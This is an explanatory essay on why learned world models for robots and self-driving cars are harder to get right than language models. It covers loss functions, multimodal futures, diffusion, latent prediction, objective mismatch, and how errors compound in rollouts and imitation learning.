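# Why learned predictive models are harder to get right in robotics and self-driving than in language

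## What is being predicted in text, in a robot and in a car

A predictive model estimates what comes next from what has happened so far. Engineers have long written such models by hand, for instance from equations of motion, but a learned model gets its behaviour from examples. The most familiar learned models are language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots, translation programs and coding assistants all work this way. A world model predicts what the things around a robot or a car will do next, usually given what the machine itself is about to do.

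Predicting the physical world has been harder to get right than predicting text. In *World Models*, a survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) connect this gap with Moravec's paradox, the old observation that computers handle chess and language more readily than the sensing and moving that any animal manages. The paradox doesn't explain the gap, and an explanation has to start with the models' inputs and outputs, which already differ between the two tasks.

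### A list of possible next tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In its example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, "that" 0.08, and a word like "wasn't" a probability near zero. To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program can write a whole essay by repeating these steps, with each word it draws becoming part of the model's next input.

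Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training a model to give these probabilities is called next-token prediction. Common English words are mostly one token each, but words in other languages tend to split into more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) gives 50,257 entries for the older GPT-2 and 262,144 for Google's recent Gemma models. Qwen3.8, a current open model, uses 248,077, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). A model can still represent any text, because 256 of the entries stand for single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and it can use these to spell out whatever the longer tokens don't cover.

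The next event in a text is always one entry on a known list, and the text later shows which one. Training text also reflects choices its writers made. Someone who types "the peach is bruised" has already decided what counts as an object, which of its properties to mention and what to leave out. A camera pointed at the same peach records a grid of brightness values, with none of those decisions made. In Woods's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann says that early attempts to fine-tune language models for physical tasks only half worked, and attributes this to the mismatch between discrete tokens and the continuous data of video and movement.

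### State, observation and action

The vocabulary for the physical case comes from control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and reward). World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sets it out as a loop. An agent, say a robot, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next: each object, its position, its velocity, its other properties. The agent never has the state itself. It has observations, the partial and noisy reports of its sensors, and it picks its next action from those. In symbols:

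s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

o(t) = g(s(t)) + noise

Here s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is the action and o(t) is the observation. The function f is the dynamics, or how the world actually changes from one moment to the next. The function g describes how the sensors turn the state into a reading. For a camera, g flattens a three-dimensional scene into an image, which leaves out weight, friction and whatever lies behind the nearest surface. Noise is the part of a reading that does not come from the scene, such as grain in a dark image. When the next state depends on chance or another person's choice, f returns a probability for each of many next states instead of a single one.

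Nobody hands the designer f. A world model is a learned stand-in for it, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write the general form (leaving aside an optional language instruction) as

p(x(t+1), …, x(t+H) | x(t), a(t), …, a(t+H−1))

which is the probability of the next H states, given the present one and the H actions the robot will take. They write x because the model may work with something other than the true state. It could be a camera image, a compressed numerical summary of one, or a list of objects and their relations. In practice it is most often video. Hou and colleagues are strict about the actions, though. A program that produces plausible footage does not count for them as a world model unless the footage changes in the right way when the robot does something different. The term for a model that takes a sequence of low-level motor commands and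 predicts what the sensors will then show is action-conditioned world model.

A model has access only to observations, so it has to infer the state from the history of sensor readings and the robot's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the ideal result as a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Sitzmann gives an example from a video model that imitates Minecraft. If a player looks at a mountain, turns away and turns back, the mountain may have changed shape or disappeared. The mountain was still part of the state while the player looked away, but it was no longer in the observation, and the model kept no record of it.

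One can force text into the same notation. The state is the text so far, the action is appending a token, and the next state is the old text plus that token. Then f is known exactly and is deterministic, so the model only has to learn to predict which token a writer would choose, whereas a robot's model has to learn f itself.

### Policies, rollouts and loops

A policy is the rule or network that chooses a robot's or car's actions based on what it observes. It is easy to confuse with a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action, partly because one network can do both jobs. Many robots have only a policy, so they react to what their cameras show without computing what would happen if they did something else.

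To look more than one step ahead, a program feeds the world model's prediction back in as the next input:

ŝ(t+1) = f̂(ŝ(t), a(t)), then ŝ(t+2) = f̂(ŝ(t+1), a(t+1)), and so on

The hats mark estimates. Such a chain is called a rollout, and its length is the horizon. Twenty steps of 0.1 seconds each give a horizon of two seconds. A language model writes an essay in the same way, except that a rollout also needs an action at each step.

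A system runs in open loop when it fixes its actions in advance and carries them out without using feedback. For example, a gripper is in open loop if it closes by a set amount regardless of its sensor readings. A system runs in closed loop when each action changes what it observes next and it can correct itself. Most real machines mix the two. Hou and colleagues note that current robot policies usually output a chunk of several actions at once, and the robot is in open loop while it carries out a chunk without new observations.

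"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" also describe tests. An open-loop test compares a driving model's predictions with a recording, in which the other cars' behavior stays the same whatever the model would have had its own car do. In a closed-loop test, the other cars respond to what the model's car does.

### Four uses, and what an error costs in each

Planning is the oldest use. The machine predicts where several candidate sequences of actions will lead, scores the outcomes and carries out the best sequence. A prediction error leads immediately to a bad action, although a machine that replans after every step can recover from a small one. The model must also be fast. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a simulator good enough for testing may be too slow for planning on board, and according to *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), many driving systems use their world models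 mainly offline or as an aid in training.

Engineers also train policies on imagined rollouts to reduce wear on the real robot. Zidan and colleagues trace the modern version to Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained a policy inside an environment that a neural network generated and then transferred it to the original task. But this training rewards whatever scores well inside the model, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. If a model lets fingers sink harmlessly into fruit, for example, the policy will learn to squeeze, and the mistake won't show until the policy runs on real hardware.

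Testing a finished policy is a separate use, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a model's success at the other uses does not show whether it can do this one. Testing with a model is attractive because, as *DeltaWorld* (2026) points out, tests on a real robot need a person to supervise and reset the scene each time, use up hours of hardware time, and are hard to start twice from exactly the same arrangement. For cars, a model can also generate the rare dangerous scenes that real recordings contain too few of, according to *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025). A wrong prediction in testing does harm indirectly, by misleading the people who read the result, who may then release a policy that fails or discard one that works.

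The last use is mostly in driving, where a car has to forecast what other road users will do. Several futures are usually possible, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a forecast can be good and still differ from what happened in the one available recording. A car that wrongly expects a cyclist to give way may hit the cyclist, while one that expects everyone to pull out will brake unnecessarily and hold up traffic.

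Russell Wald writes in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* that the risks of language models are mostly risks of bad information, whereas a wrong physical prediction can injure or kill. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose can also hurt someone, but a person normally reads its answer before anything happens, while a robot's gripper closes without anyone checking the prediction first.

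### A sentence, a peach and a junction

A language model given the words "So long and thanks for" has to predict how the text continues. A robot has to predict what will happen as its gripper closes on a ripe peach in a crate. A car approaching a junction at 50 kilometres an hour has to predict what will happen there while a parked van blocks the view into the side road.

| | Sentence | Gripper | Car |
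|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The tokens so far | Camera images, joint angles, perhaps finger force, and the planned finger movement | Camera and perhaps radar or laser readings, a map, the car's speed, and its planned steering and braking |
| Outputs | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | The next images, or the next positions of fingers and fruit | Likely paths of the other road users for each thing the car might do |
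| Time allowed | No physical deadline; a reader waits | The moment between first touch and a bruise or a slip | A few seconds at most, with 14 metres of road gone in each |
| Unseen | What the writer meant to say | The far side of the peach, its firmness and weight, any moisture on the skin | Whatever is behind the van, the intentions of other drivers, the grip of the road |

If a language model takes an extra second to choose the next word, the text it is continuing doesn't change. A poor choice of word is also easy to correct, because a person can delete it.

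A firm peach and a soft one can look nearly the same in an image, and so can a dry peach and a damp one, so the predictions for all of them agree until the robot's fingers first touch the fruit. After that, the outcomes differ. A firm peach stops the fingers, a soft one gives way, and a damp one may shoot out sideways. The robot can learn which kind it has by touching it, but by then it may already have damaged the fruit.

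A self-driving car at a junction should not touch anything, so the difficulty is predicting what other drivers will do. A van may be hiding a driver who has not yet decided whether to pull out. That driver may take the gap if the car slows, but wait if it holds its speed. A forecast of the scene therefore has to account for the car's own action.

### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for the difference are in circulation. They overlap, and each has to deal with a fact that sits awkwardly with it.

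One difference is that a language model assigns a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary, while there is no finite list of the ways a peach can move. However, engineers can also convert video into tokens. GAIA-1, a driving model described in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, works on sequences of video, text and action tokens.

Error growth, another possible reason for the difficulty, also affects language models. Small mistakes build on each other when a rollout feeds a model's own output back in, but language models can write at length even though they work this way whenever they write.

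Robots and cars also have to deal with hidden state and sensor noise. A robot's camera can't see the far side of a peach, and a van can hide the road behind it from a car's sensors. Text has a lot of hidden state too, including everything its writer knew but didn't write down.

A fourth possible reason for the difficulty is contact between objects, which can change their motion almost at once and depends on properties that a camera does not show. This might explain the difficulty with grippers, but it is unlikely to explain the difficulty with cars, which are meant to avoid touching anything but the road.

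The fields also differ in how much data is available. People have been putting text online for decades, while World Labs estimates that three-dimensional data with geometry and material properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. A company with a fleet of cars can record driving all day, however, so any shortage of driving data would be in the right kind of driving rather than in total hours.

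## Theory: scoring a prediction of words and a prediction of the physical world

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how poorly its predictions match what happened. Most sensible losses lead to the same prediction when only one future is possible, but when there are several, the choice of loss determines what even a perfectly trained model will output. The usual loss for text handles multiple possible futures well, while the simplest loss for positions and pixels does not.

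### Log-loss over a vocabulary

A language model computes a raw score z(i) for every token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and raising one of them lowers the others. Log-loss is −log p(i) for the token i that came next. With the probabilities given earlier for "So long and thanks for", the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 1.90 if it is "your". If the next word had a probability of one in a million, the loss would be 13.8.

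Suppose that token i follows this text with frequency q(i). The average loss is then −Σ q(i) log p(i), which is smallest when p(i) = q(i) for every token. A score that only the true distribution can optimize is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The best prediction therefore gives "all", "the" and "your" their true probabilities, and the program picks one only when it draws a word.

In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra argued that prediction had worked better for text than for video because nobody can list all possible video frames and score each one, as a model can with words. A text model unsure between "lion" and "cheetah", for example, can give both a high score. They thought that suitable probability distributions over frames might never be available.

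### Squared error and the average future

Without a list, the simplest approach is to have the model output one number, or one image, and penalise the squared distance to what happened. Let y be the true value, m its average over the possible futures and c the prediction. Then

E[(y − c)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − c)²

where E means the average over futures. (The cross term, 2(m − c)E[y − m], is zero because y − m averages to zero.) The prediction c appears only in the last term, so the best choice is c = m, whether or not the average is itself a possible future.

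Take a car that will swerve around an obstacle, 3 metres to the left or 3 metres to the right with equal chance. Counting right as positive, y is −3 or +3, and the expected squared error is

½(c + 3)² + ½(c − 3)² = c² + 9

Predicting a swerve to the right gives an average squared error of 18, although it is correct half the time. Predicting straight ahead gives 9, the lowest possible, even though the car never goes straight. In an image, the same averaging happens at each pixel, so the picture with the lowest squared error shows a half-transparent car on both sides of the road.

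Squared error is a form of log-loss. If a model outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on c, its log-loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. The problem is the assumption of a single peak. Letting the model learn the width doesn't fix this, because the best bell curve for the swerve has a standard deviation of 3 metres and still peaks straight ahead.

How much the averaging matters depends on how often the data contain distinct actions for the same situation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared robot policies on 28 imitation benchmarks. With the same network design, policies that used squared error mostly matched policies that can represent several actions, except on a few tasks that need high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. When a policy that draws its actions at random instead carried out the average of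 64 draws, its success on the tool task fell only from 80% to 76%. Even in symmetrical situations, the draws formed one cluster rather than two.

This is good evidence that averaging is a smaller problem for policies than many researchers had assumed. The evidence applies less well to forecasting, because a policy needs only one action that works and can always go left, while a car forecasting another driver has to allow for whatever that driver does.

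### Ways to keep both futures open

A model needs a loss that compares its distribution with the true one, and a way to draw samples from its own distribution. A finite vocabulary makes both easy, but *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is not strictly necessary.

The model can output a **mixture** of several bell curves, each with a weight, a centre and a width. Two narrow curves at −3 and +3, each with weight ½, describe the swerve well, and log-loss works as before. However, the designer has to fix the number of curves in advance, which limits the distributions the model can represent, as Li and colleagues note. The number needed also grows quickly with the number of road users. Ten road users who can each do one of two things have 1,024 joint futures.

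**Discrete video tokens.** Engineers can also build a vocabulary for images. An encoder network compresses each patch of a frame into a short vector, and the program finds the nearest entry in a learned codebook and uses that entry's number as the token. A model then predicts tokens with log-loss, as for text, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. This process loses detail, and *Frequency Autoregressive Image Generation with Continuous Tokens* (2025) describes the loss as significant for natural images. Li and colleagues add that such tokenisers are hard to train.

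Predicting many tokens at once can also produce inconsistent sequences. Suppose ten tokens describe the swerving car's path, and the model correctly assigns each one a 50% probability of left and 50% of right. Drawing the tokens independently then produces a zigzag. Language models avoid this by drawing one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before.

Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, measured the effect in robot policies that divide each coordinate of a movement into 512 bins. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, policies with independent tokens succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% for squared-error regression. Sharpening the token probabilities raised the success rate to 49.2%. Refining all the tokens together over several passes raised it to 53.9%, about the same as a continuous method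 (52.7%). They concluded that the main problem was incompatible tokens, not the coarseness of the bins.

**Diffusion.** Diffusion models, and the closely related flow-matching models, build a sample gradually out of random noise. In training, the program takes a real future x, draws random noise ε and mixes them:

x(τ) = (1 − τ)x + τε

where τ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture and learns, by squared error, to predict the direction ε − x. To generate a future, the program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

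Squared error works here because the network averages only over the futures that fit the partly formed sample. In the swerve example, with noise drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation 1, if the sample is at 0.5 when τ is 0.9, the average of the futures that fit is 0.55 metres to the right, so the outcome is still mostly undecided. If the sample is at 1 when τ is 0.5, a swerve to the right is about 160,000 times as likely to have produced it as a swerve to the left, and the average is almost exactly 3 metres to the right. Half of the starting points end on each side, and practically none end in the middle.

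This approach needs a lot of computation. The driving model in *Orbis* (Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) takes 30 steps to generate each frame, so a six-second rollout at five frames a second takes 900 runs of the network. The output is also a sample, whereas a language model provides a table of probabilities. To estimate the chance of a left swerve, one has to generate many futures and count how many contain one. That estimate may still be wrong, since *Orbis* reports that the model's trajectories are varied but do not seem to follow the true probabilities.

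LeCun and Misra's doubts about video therefore seem too pessimistic about generating plausible futures, but better founded about calculating how likely each future is.

LeCun prefers to predict in a latent space rather than predict pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns the present and future frames into vectors, and a predictor tries to compute the future vector from the present one. The loss is the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. The encoder can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf, so the model doesn't have to predict them.

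When prediction error is measured in latent space, the encoder can reduce it to zero by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes the model useless. LeCun and Misra call this collapse. Preventing it takes an extra measure, such as training on mismatched pairs whose vectors must stay apart. Using a latent space also doesn't prevent averaging by itself. If the vectors for left and right differ, a predictor with a single output will still tend to output a vector between them. To address this, LeCun and Misra add an input whose value selects one of the possible futures.

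Latent predictions are also hard to inspect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts that pixel-perfect prediction is the wrong goal but argues that reconstructing an image is a good way to find out what a representation has lost. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, note that nothing forces the latent numbers to correspond to position, momentum or contact.

### When a lower loss does not give better actions

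Suppose the crate of peaches stands under a tree, and the robot's camera records images of 65,536 pixels (256 by 256). Moving leaves and shadows fill 30,000 of them, and the contact between finger and fruit fills 100. If the average error per pixel is the same everywhere, predicting the contact perfectly lowers the total loss by as much as reducing the error on the leaves and shadows by 0.33%. A network with limited capacity will therefore reach a lower loss if it uses that capacity to predict the leaves and shadows.

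Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the model to predict one step ahead accurately, then use it to choose actions that succeed. Lambert and colleagues found that more accurate predictions do not always lead to more successful actions. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood, which is log-loss with the sign reversed, so replacing squared error with log-loss does not remove the problem.

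Suppose a model's average error over its training data is e, and the situations that a planner steers into make up a fraction δ of those data. The average error in those situations can be as large as e/δ. With e = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it can be 10. Planning makes this worse because the search, like training on imagined rollouts, favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, warn that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model errs. Some errors don't affect planning, however. If a model overestimates the result of every action by the same amount, it still ranks the actions correctly, so the planner still chooses the best one.

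*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several partial remedies. Lambert and colleagues give some training examples more weight than others, while Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. These methods need a task or a reward to determine what matters, and ordinary video comes with neither. Latent prediction can discard irrelevant details like leaves without a task, but training pushes its encoder to discard whatever is hard to predict, including details that matter, such as whether a damp peach will slip.

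### Dynamics that the observations do not settle

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, make the stronger claim that training a model to predict observations may fail to identify the dynamics that an action depends on, however low the loss gets. Suppose two candidate dynamics, f₁ and f₂, assign the same probability to every observation under the actions in the training data, but different probabilities under a new action a′. Any loss computed from those observations is then equal for both, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, and the model's prediction for a′ will depend on incidental details of its design.

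For example, a large collection of videos of people handling fruit might show them holding soft peaches gently and firm ones more tightly, so that almost none bruise. The videos are as consistent with the theory that peaches don't bruise as with the theory that they bruise under pressure and people adjust their grip. A robot can find out which is true only by squeezing a soft peach hard.

It is hard to dispute that this can happen. Thorpe and colleagues accept that the dynamics can sometimes be identified, through varied actions, direct access to the state, or built-in physical knowledge. In one of their simulations, a robot pours an unknown liquid in a fixed way, estimates its viscosity from how the receiving glass fills, and then plans a second pour to transfer half a glass. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training data leave gaps that matter.

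Language models face less of this problem when they generate text, since the effect of appending a token doesn't have to be learned.

### Swapping the methods

Researchers have tried building language models without a vocabulary and world models with one. If the lack of a vocabulary were the only reason the physical world is harder to model, those language models should struggle and those world models should do well.

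Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, compress every four tokens into one vector of 128 numbers and train a model to predict the next vector. Predicting vectors rules out softmax, log-loss and the standard measures of quality that depend on them. At first the vectors were also practically impossible to learn from, because a vector with a slight error could decode into unrelated text. The researchers had to retrain the encoder with added noise until small errors became harmless.

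In place of log-loss they use the energy score, which needs only samples from the model. In its usual form it is

E|x′ − x″| − 2E|x − y|

where x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model, y is what happened, and higher is better. In the swerve example, always predicting straight ahead scores −6, and so does always predicting right. Predicting each side half the time scores −3. The score is strictly proper, and *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) applies it to images, producing each continuous token in one pass of the network. The resulting language model performs about as well as strong conventional ones for less computation. So language without a vocabulary is harder to set up, but it works.

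The opposite test gives mixed results. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) built a small Pac-Man game with three ghosts that move at random. Each two-by-two block of cells has at most 2,401 possible contents, so a vocabulary of that size can represent every block exactly. All their models learned the predictable parts of the game almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they handled the ghosts. A model trained with a fifth of the full budget, which predicted tokens one by one and always took the most probable, still followed every rule after 64 steps in about 86% of rollouts. The continuous models did worse, and characters sometimes disappeared.

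A model can follow the rules and still get the probabilities wrong. Parisot and colleagues compared predicted ghost positions with the true distribution, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and lower is better. A model that sampled tokens one by one scored 0.30, the two continuous models scored 0.33 and 0.34, and a token model that filled in whole frames scored 0.67. A vocabulary lets a model represent the right probabilities, but its accuracy also depends on how it combines the tokens.

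On real driving video, the ranking reverses. Mousakhan and colleagues built one tokeniser that works with or without a codebook, and their continuous model clearly beat the token model. The token model repeated the previous frame's token at each position about 45% of the time, compared with 29% in real footage, and it missed small movements of objects. *Orbis 2* (2026) also found that continuous representations are less brittle. Lost detail is a plausible but unproven reason for the reversal. Parisot and colleagues found that a lossy tokeniser hardly degraded long rollouts in a simple 3D maze, but the maze had plain colours and no texture, so there was little fine detail to lose.

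Words in a text also differ in importance, but log-loss doesn't account for this. In "do not squeeze the peach", it gives "not" no more weight than "the", although "not" reverses the instruction. Shao and colleagues complain that much of large models' effort goes to simple tokens that carry little information. But most trivial words are easy to predict, so their loss soon falls close to zero and they stop affecting training much. Some remain hard to predict, such as a writer's choice between "big" and "large". In video, trivial details such as the movement of leaves are often unpredictable, so they keep adding to the loss.

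The other remaining difference is in the tokens themselves. A text tokeniser is exactly reversible, but the image tokeniser of Mousakhan and colleagues keeps only two codebook entries, or 24 bits, for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, which takes 6,144 bits to store in ordinary colour. It has to discard nearly everything before any action has shown which details matter, and it could easily drop the faint shine of moisture on a peach.

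## Theory: how small errors grow over many steps

Engineers usually train a world model to predict one step ahead from real recordings. In a rollout, the model takes its own predictions as input, so an error in one step shifts the starting point of the next.

### The basic bound

Suppose a world model predicts the position of a peach on a tray. Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted and true positions after k steps, with e(0) = 0. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step when it starts from the true position. Let L be the largest factor by which the model stretches the distance between two starting points in one step. If two positions start 10 mm apart and the model predicts that they will be 11 mm apart after one step, L is at least 1.1.

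*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard derivation, which compares three positions: the model's prediction from its own slightly wrong position, the prediction it would have made from the true position, and the peach's real next position. The two predictions are at most L·e(k) apart. The prediction from the true position is at most ε from the real one. Therefore

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

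Starting from zero, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

e(H) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH if L is exactly 1. With ε = 1 mm the limits are:

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | 138 m |

A peach in a bowl is an example of the first row, because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. On a flat tray, an offset remains, and each step adds a little more error. On top of a ridge, a small difference in position determines which way the peach falls. An impact can multiply an error many times in a single step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three cases for models that predict latent vectors, where L measures stretching in the latent space.

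When L is above 1, a more accurate model extends the usable horizon only slightly. At L = 1.1, halving ε to 0.5 mm allows 57 steps instead of 50 before the upper bound on the error reaches 1.16 m. At L = 1, halving ε doubles the usable horizon.

The formula gives a worst case. It assumes that every error points in the most damaging direction, whereas real errors partly cancel. The 138-metre error it gives for the peach is also physically impossible for a robot arm. The formula is more useful for distinguishing the three cases than for predicting the error of a particular rollout.

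The L in this derivation is a property of the model, not of the real motion. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) showed that this constant plays a central role in multi-step error, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes limiting it during training as one way to control the growth. But if the real motion is unstable, a model can't have both a low L and a very small ε. Suppose two peaches that start 10 mm apart end up 11 mm apart, while the model predicts 9 mm. The model must then be wrong by at least 1 mm about one of them.

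The bound hardly matters for text, because the effect of appending a token is known exactly and no error in the dynamics can build up. Errors can still come from the choice of token. In this respect a language model is a policy that imitates human writers, so the relevant theory is that of imitation learning.

### Imitation, and mistakes that lead to other mistakes

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert from recordings. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the policy learns to output the expert's action for each recorded situation. Next-token prediction is behavior cloning in which the experts are the people who wrote the training text.

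Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into. A mistake can take it into a situation that no recording covers, where it may go on making mistakes until the task ends. A mistake at the first step can therefore spoil H steps, one at the second step H − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most about

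ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

which is less than their bound of εH². A policy that errs once in 1,000 decisions would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps if no mistake led to another. If every mistake ruins the rest of the task, the average is about 5.

Growth of this kind can really happen, even with discrete symbols. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

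H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

This formula applies to a program that continues the sequence 010101… by looking only at the last digit. After one error, every digit is wrong until a second error puts the program back in step. At ε = 1% and H = 500, about 225 digits are wrong. If the program received the correct previous digit each time, only 5 would be wrong.

A later result is more favorable to language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster, Block and Misra (2024) with showing that training with log-loss can, in some settings, eliminate the dependence on the horizon.

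The reason is easiest to see for a writer who would continue each text in exactly one way. The log-losses of the tokens add up to −log of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. If they add up to 0.01, the model reproduces the whole text with probability 99%, so the chance of any mistake is 1%, whether the text has 50 tokens or 50,000. Because a mistake is so unlikely, it hardly matters how badly the model would do after the first one.

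The total loss doesn't have to rise with length, either. A text 100 times as long supplies 100 times as many training examples, so the average loss per token can be 100 times lower. This assumes that the same network predicts every token and can represent the writer's rule. If the text kept introducing new rules, the total would rise.

### Continuous actions

The argument from log-loss requires the learner to have a good chance of choosing exactly the same action as the expert. When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, that chance is practically zero. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that sees n error-free samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but its estimate is exactly right almost nowhere. Dividing the range of actions into bins makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error,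 and Simchowitz and colleagues show that such errors can grow exponentially.

Their assumptions look mild. The learner has n recordings, each H steps long, of an expert whose action depends smoothly on the current state, with no randomness. The dynamics are also smooth and deterministic, but the learner doesn't know them and can't try anything out. Most importantly, the world is stable in a strong sense. If two runs differ in their starting states x or their actions u, the distance between them after t steps is at most

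Cρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + Σ Cρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|

with ρ below 1, where the sum runs over the steps so far. The effect of any difference therefore fades. This is true both when the expert is in control and when nobody reacts to the state at all. Going by the basic bound, one would expect small errors to die out.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially instead. They first consider policies that they call simple: smooth, dependent only on the present state, and with no randomness except noise that is the same in every state. They construct a family of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to about n^(−s/k), where s and k describe how smooth the unknown function is and how many inputs it has. But for any algorithm that produces a simple policy, there is a problem in the family where the error in actual use is at least a constant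 times

min(1.05^H · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²))

Here L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor 1.05^H is 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The paper also shows that this growth occurs with a fixed probability that doesn't shrink as the data increase, so it is not confined to rare accidents.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof rests on a pair of systems that the recordings can't tell apart. For one choice of its parameter, with p and q as the two coordinates of the state and u and v as the actions, they are

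A: p′ = 1.2p + 0.3q + u and q′ = −0.3p + 0.6q + v

B: p′ = −0.95p + 0.3q + u and q′ = 0.6q + v

where the dashes mark the next step. If nobody acts, both systems settle to zero. In A, the 1.2 alone would make p grow, but p also pushes q the other way, and q then pulls p back.

The expert in A sets u = −1.2p − 0.3q and v = 0.3p. The expert in B sets u = 0.95p − 0.3q and v = 0. With either expert, p reaches zero in one step and q shrinks by 40% per step.

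Suppose that p is zero in all the recordings of A and B. Both experts then choose u = −0.3q and v = 0, and q shrinks in the same way, so the two systems produce identical recordings. A learner that copies them learns u = ap − 0.3q, at least near zero, for some number a that the data do not determine. The next p is then (1.2 + a)p in A and (−0.95 + a)p in B. These multipliers differ by 2.15, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes them 1.075 and −1.075, so an error in p grows in size by 7.5% at every step in either system.

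Taking no action would have kept either system stable but would not have copied the expert. In A, q was pulling p back, and the learner cancels this effect by copying the term −0.3q.

The instability can multiply p only once p is nonzero, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of states in which the expert follows a curved function, which the learner can only estimate. The error in that estimate becomes the first nonzero p, and the instability then multiplies it.

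In experiments on a simulated version of the problem, the learned policies' loss on held-out recordings fell as training went on, but the policies performed worse when run. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system recovers from random pushes on its own.

If the world is unstable without the expert's control, the result is harsher still. The factor becomes 2^H, and no policy escapes it in the worst case, including policies that are abrupt, random or able to remember the past. (The proof needs the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon.)

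### Ways out of the exponential bound

When the world is stable on its own, this construction fails if the policy is allowed to break any one of the requirements for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x that follows either x′ = ρx + u or x′ = −ρx + u, where u is the policy's action, ρ is above 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy with memory can observe one step, work out the sign and cancel the motion from then on. A policy whose action also depends on the time step can set u to −ρx on odd steps and ρx on even steps, and one of the two brings x to exactly zero.

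Randomness also helps if it depends on the state. A policy that randomly chooses between ρx and −ρx has an even chance at each step of bringing the error to zero, where it stays. Otherwise the error is multiplied by 2ρ, but long runs of such steps are rare. The last option is a policy that switches abruptly between ρx and −ρx in ever narrower bands around zero.

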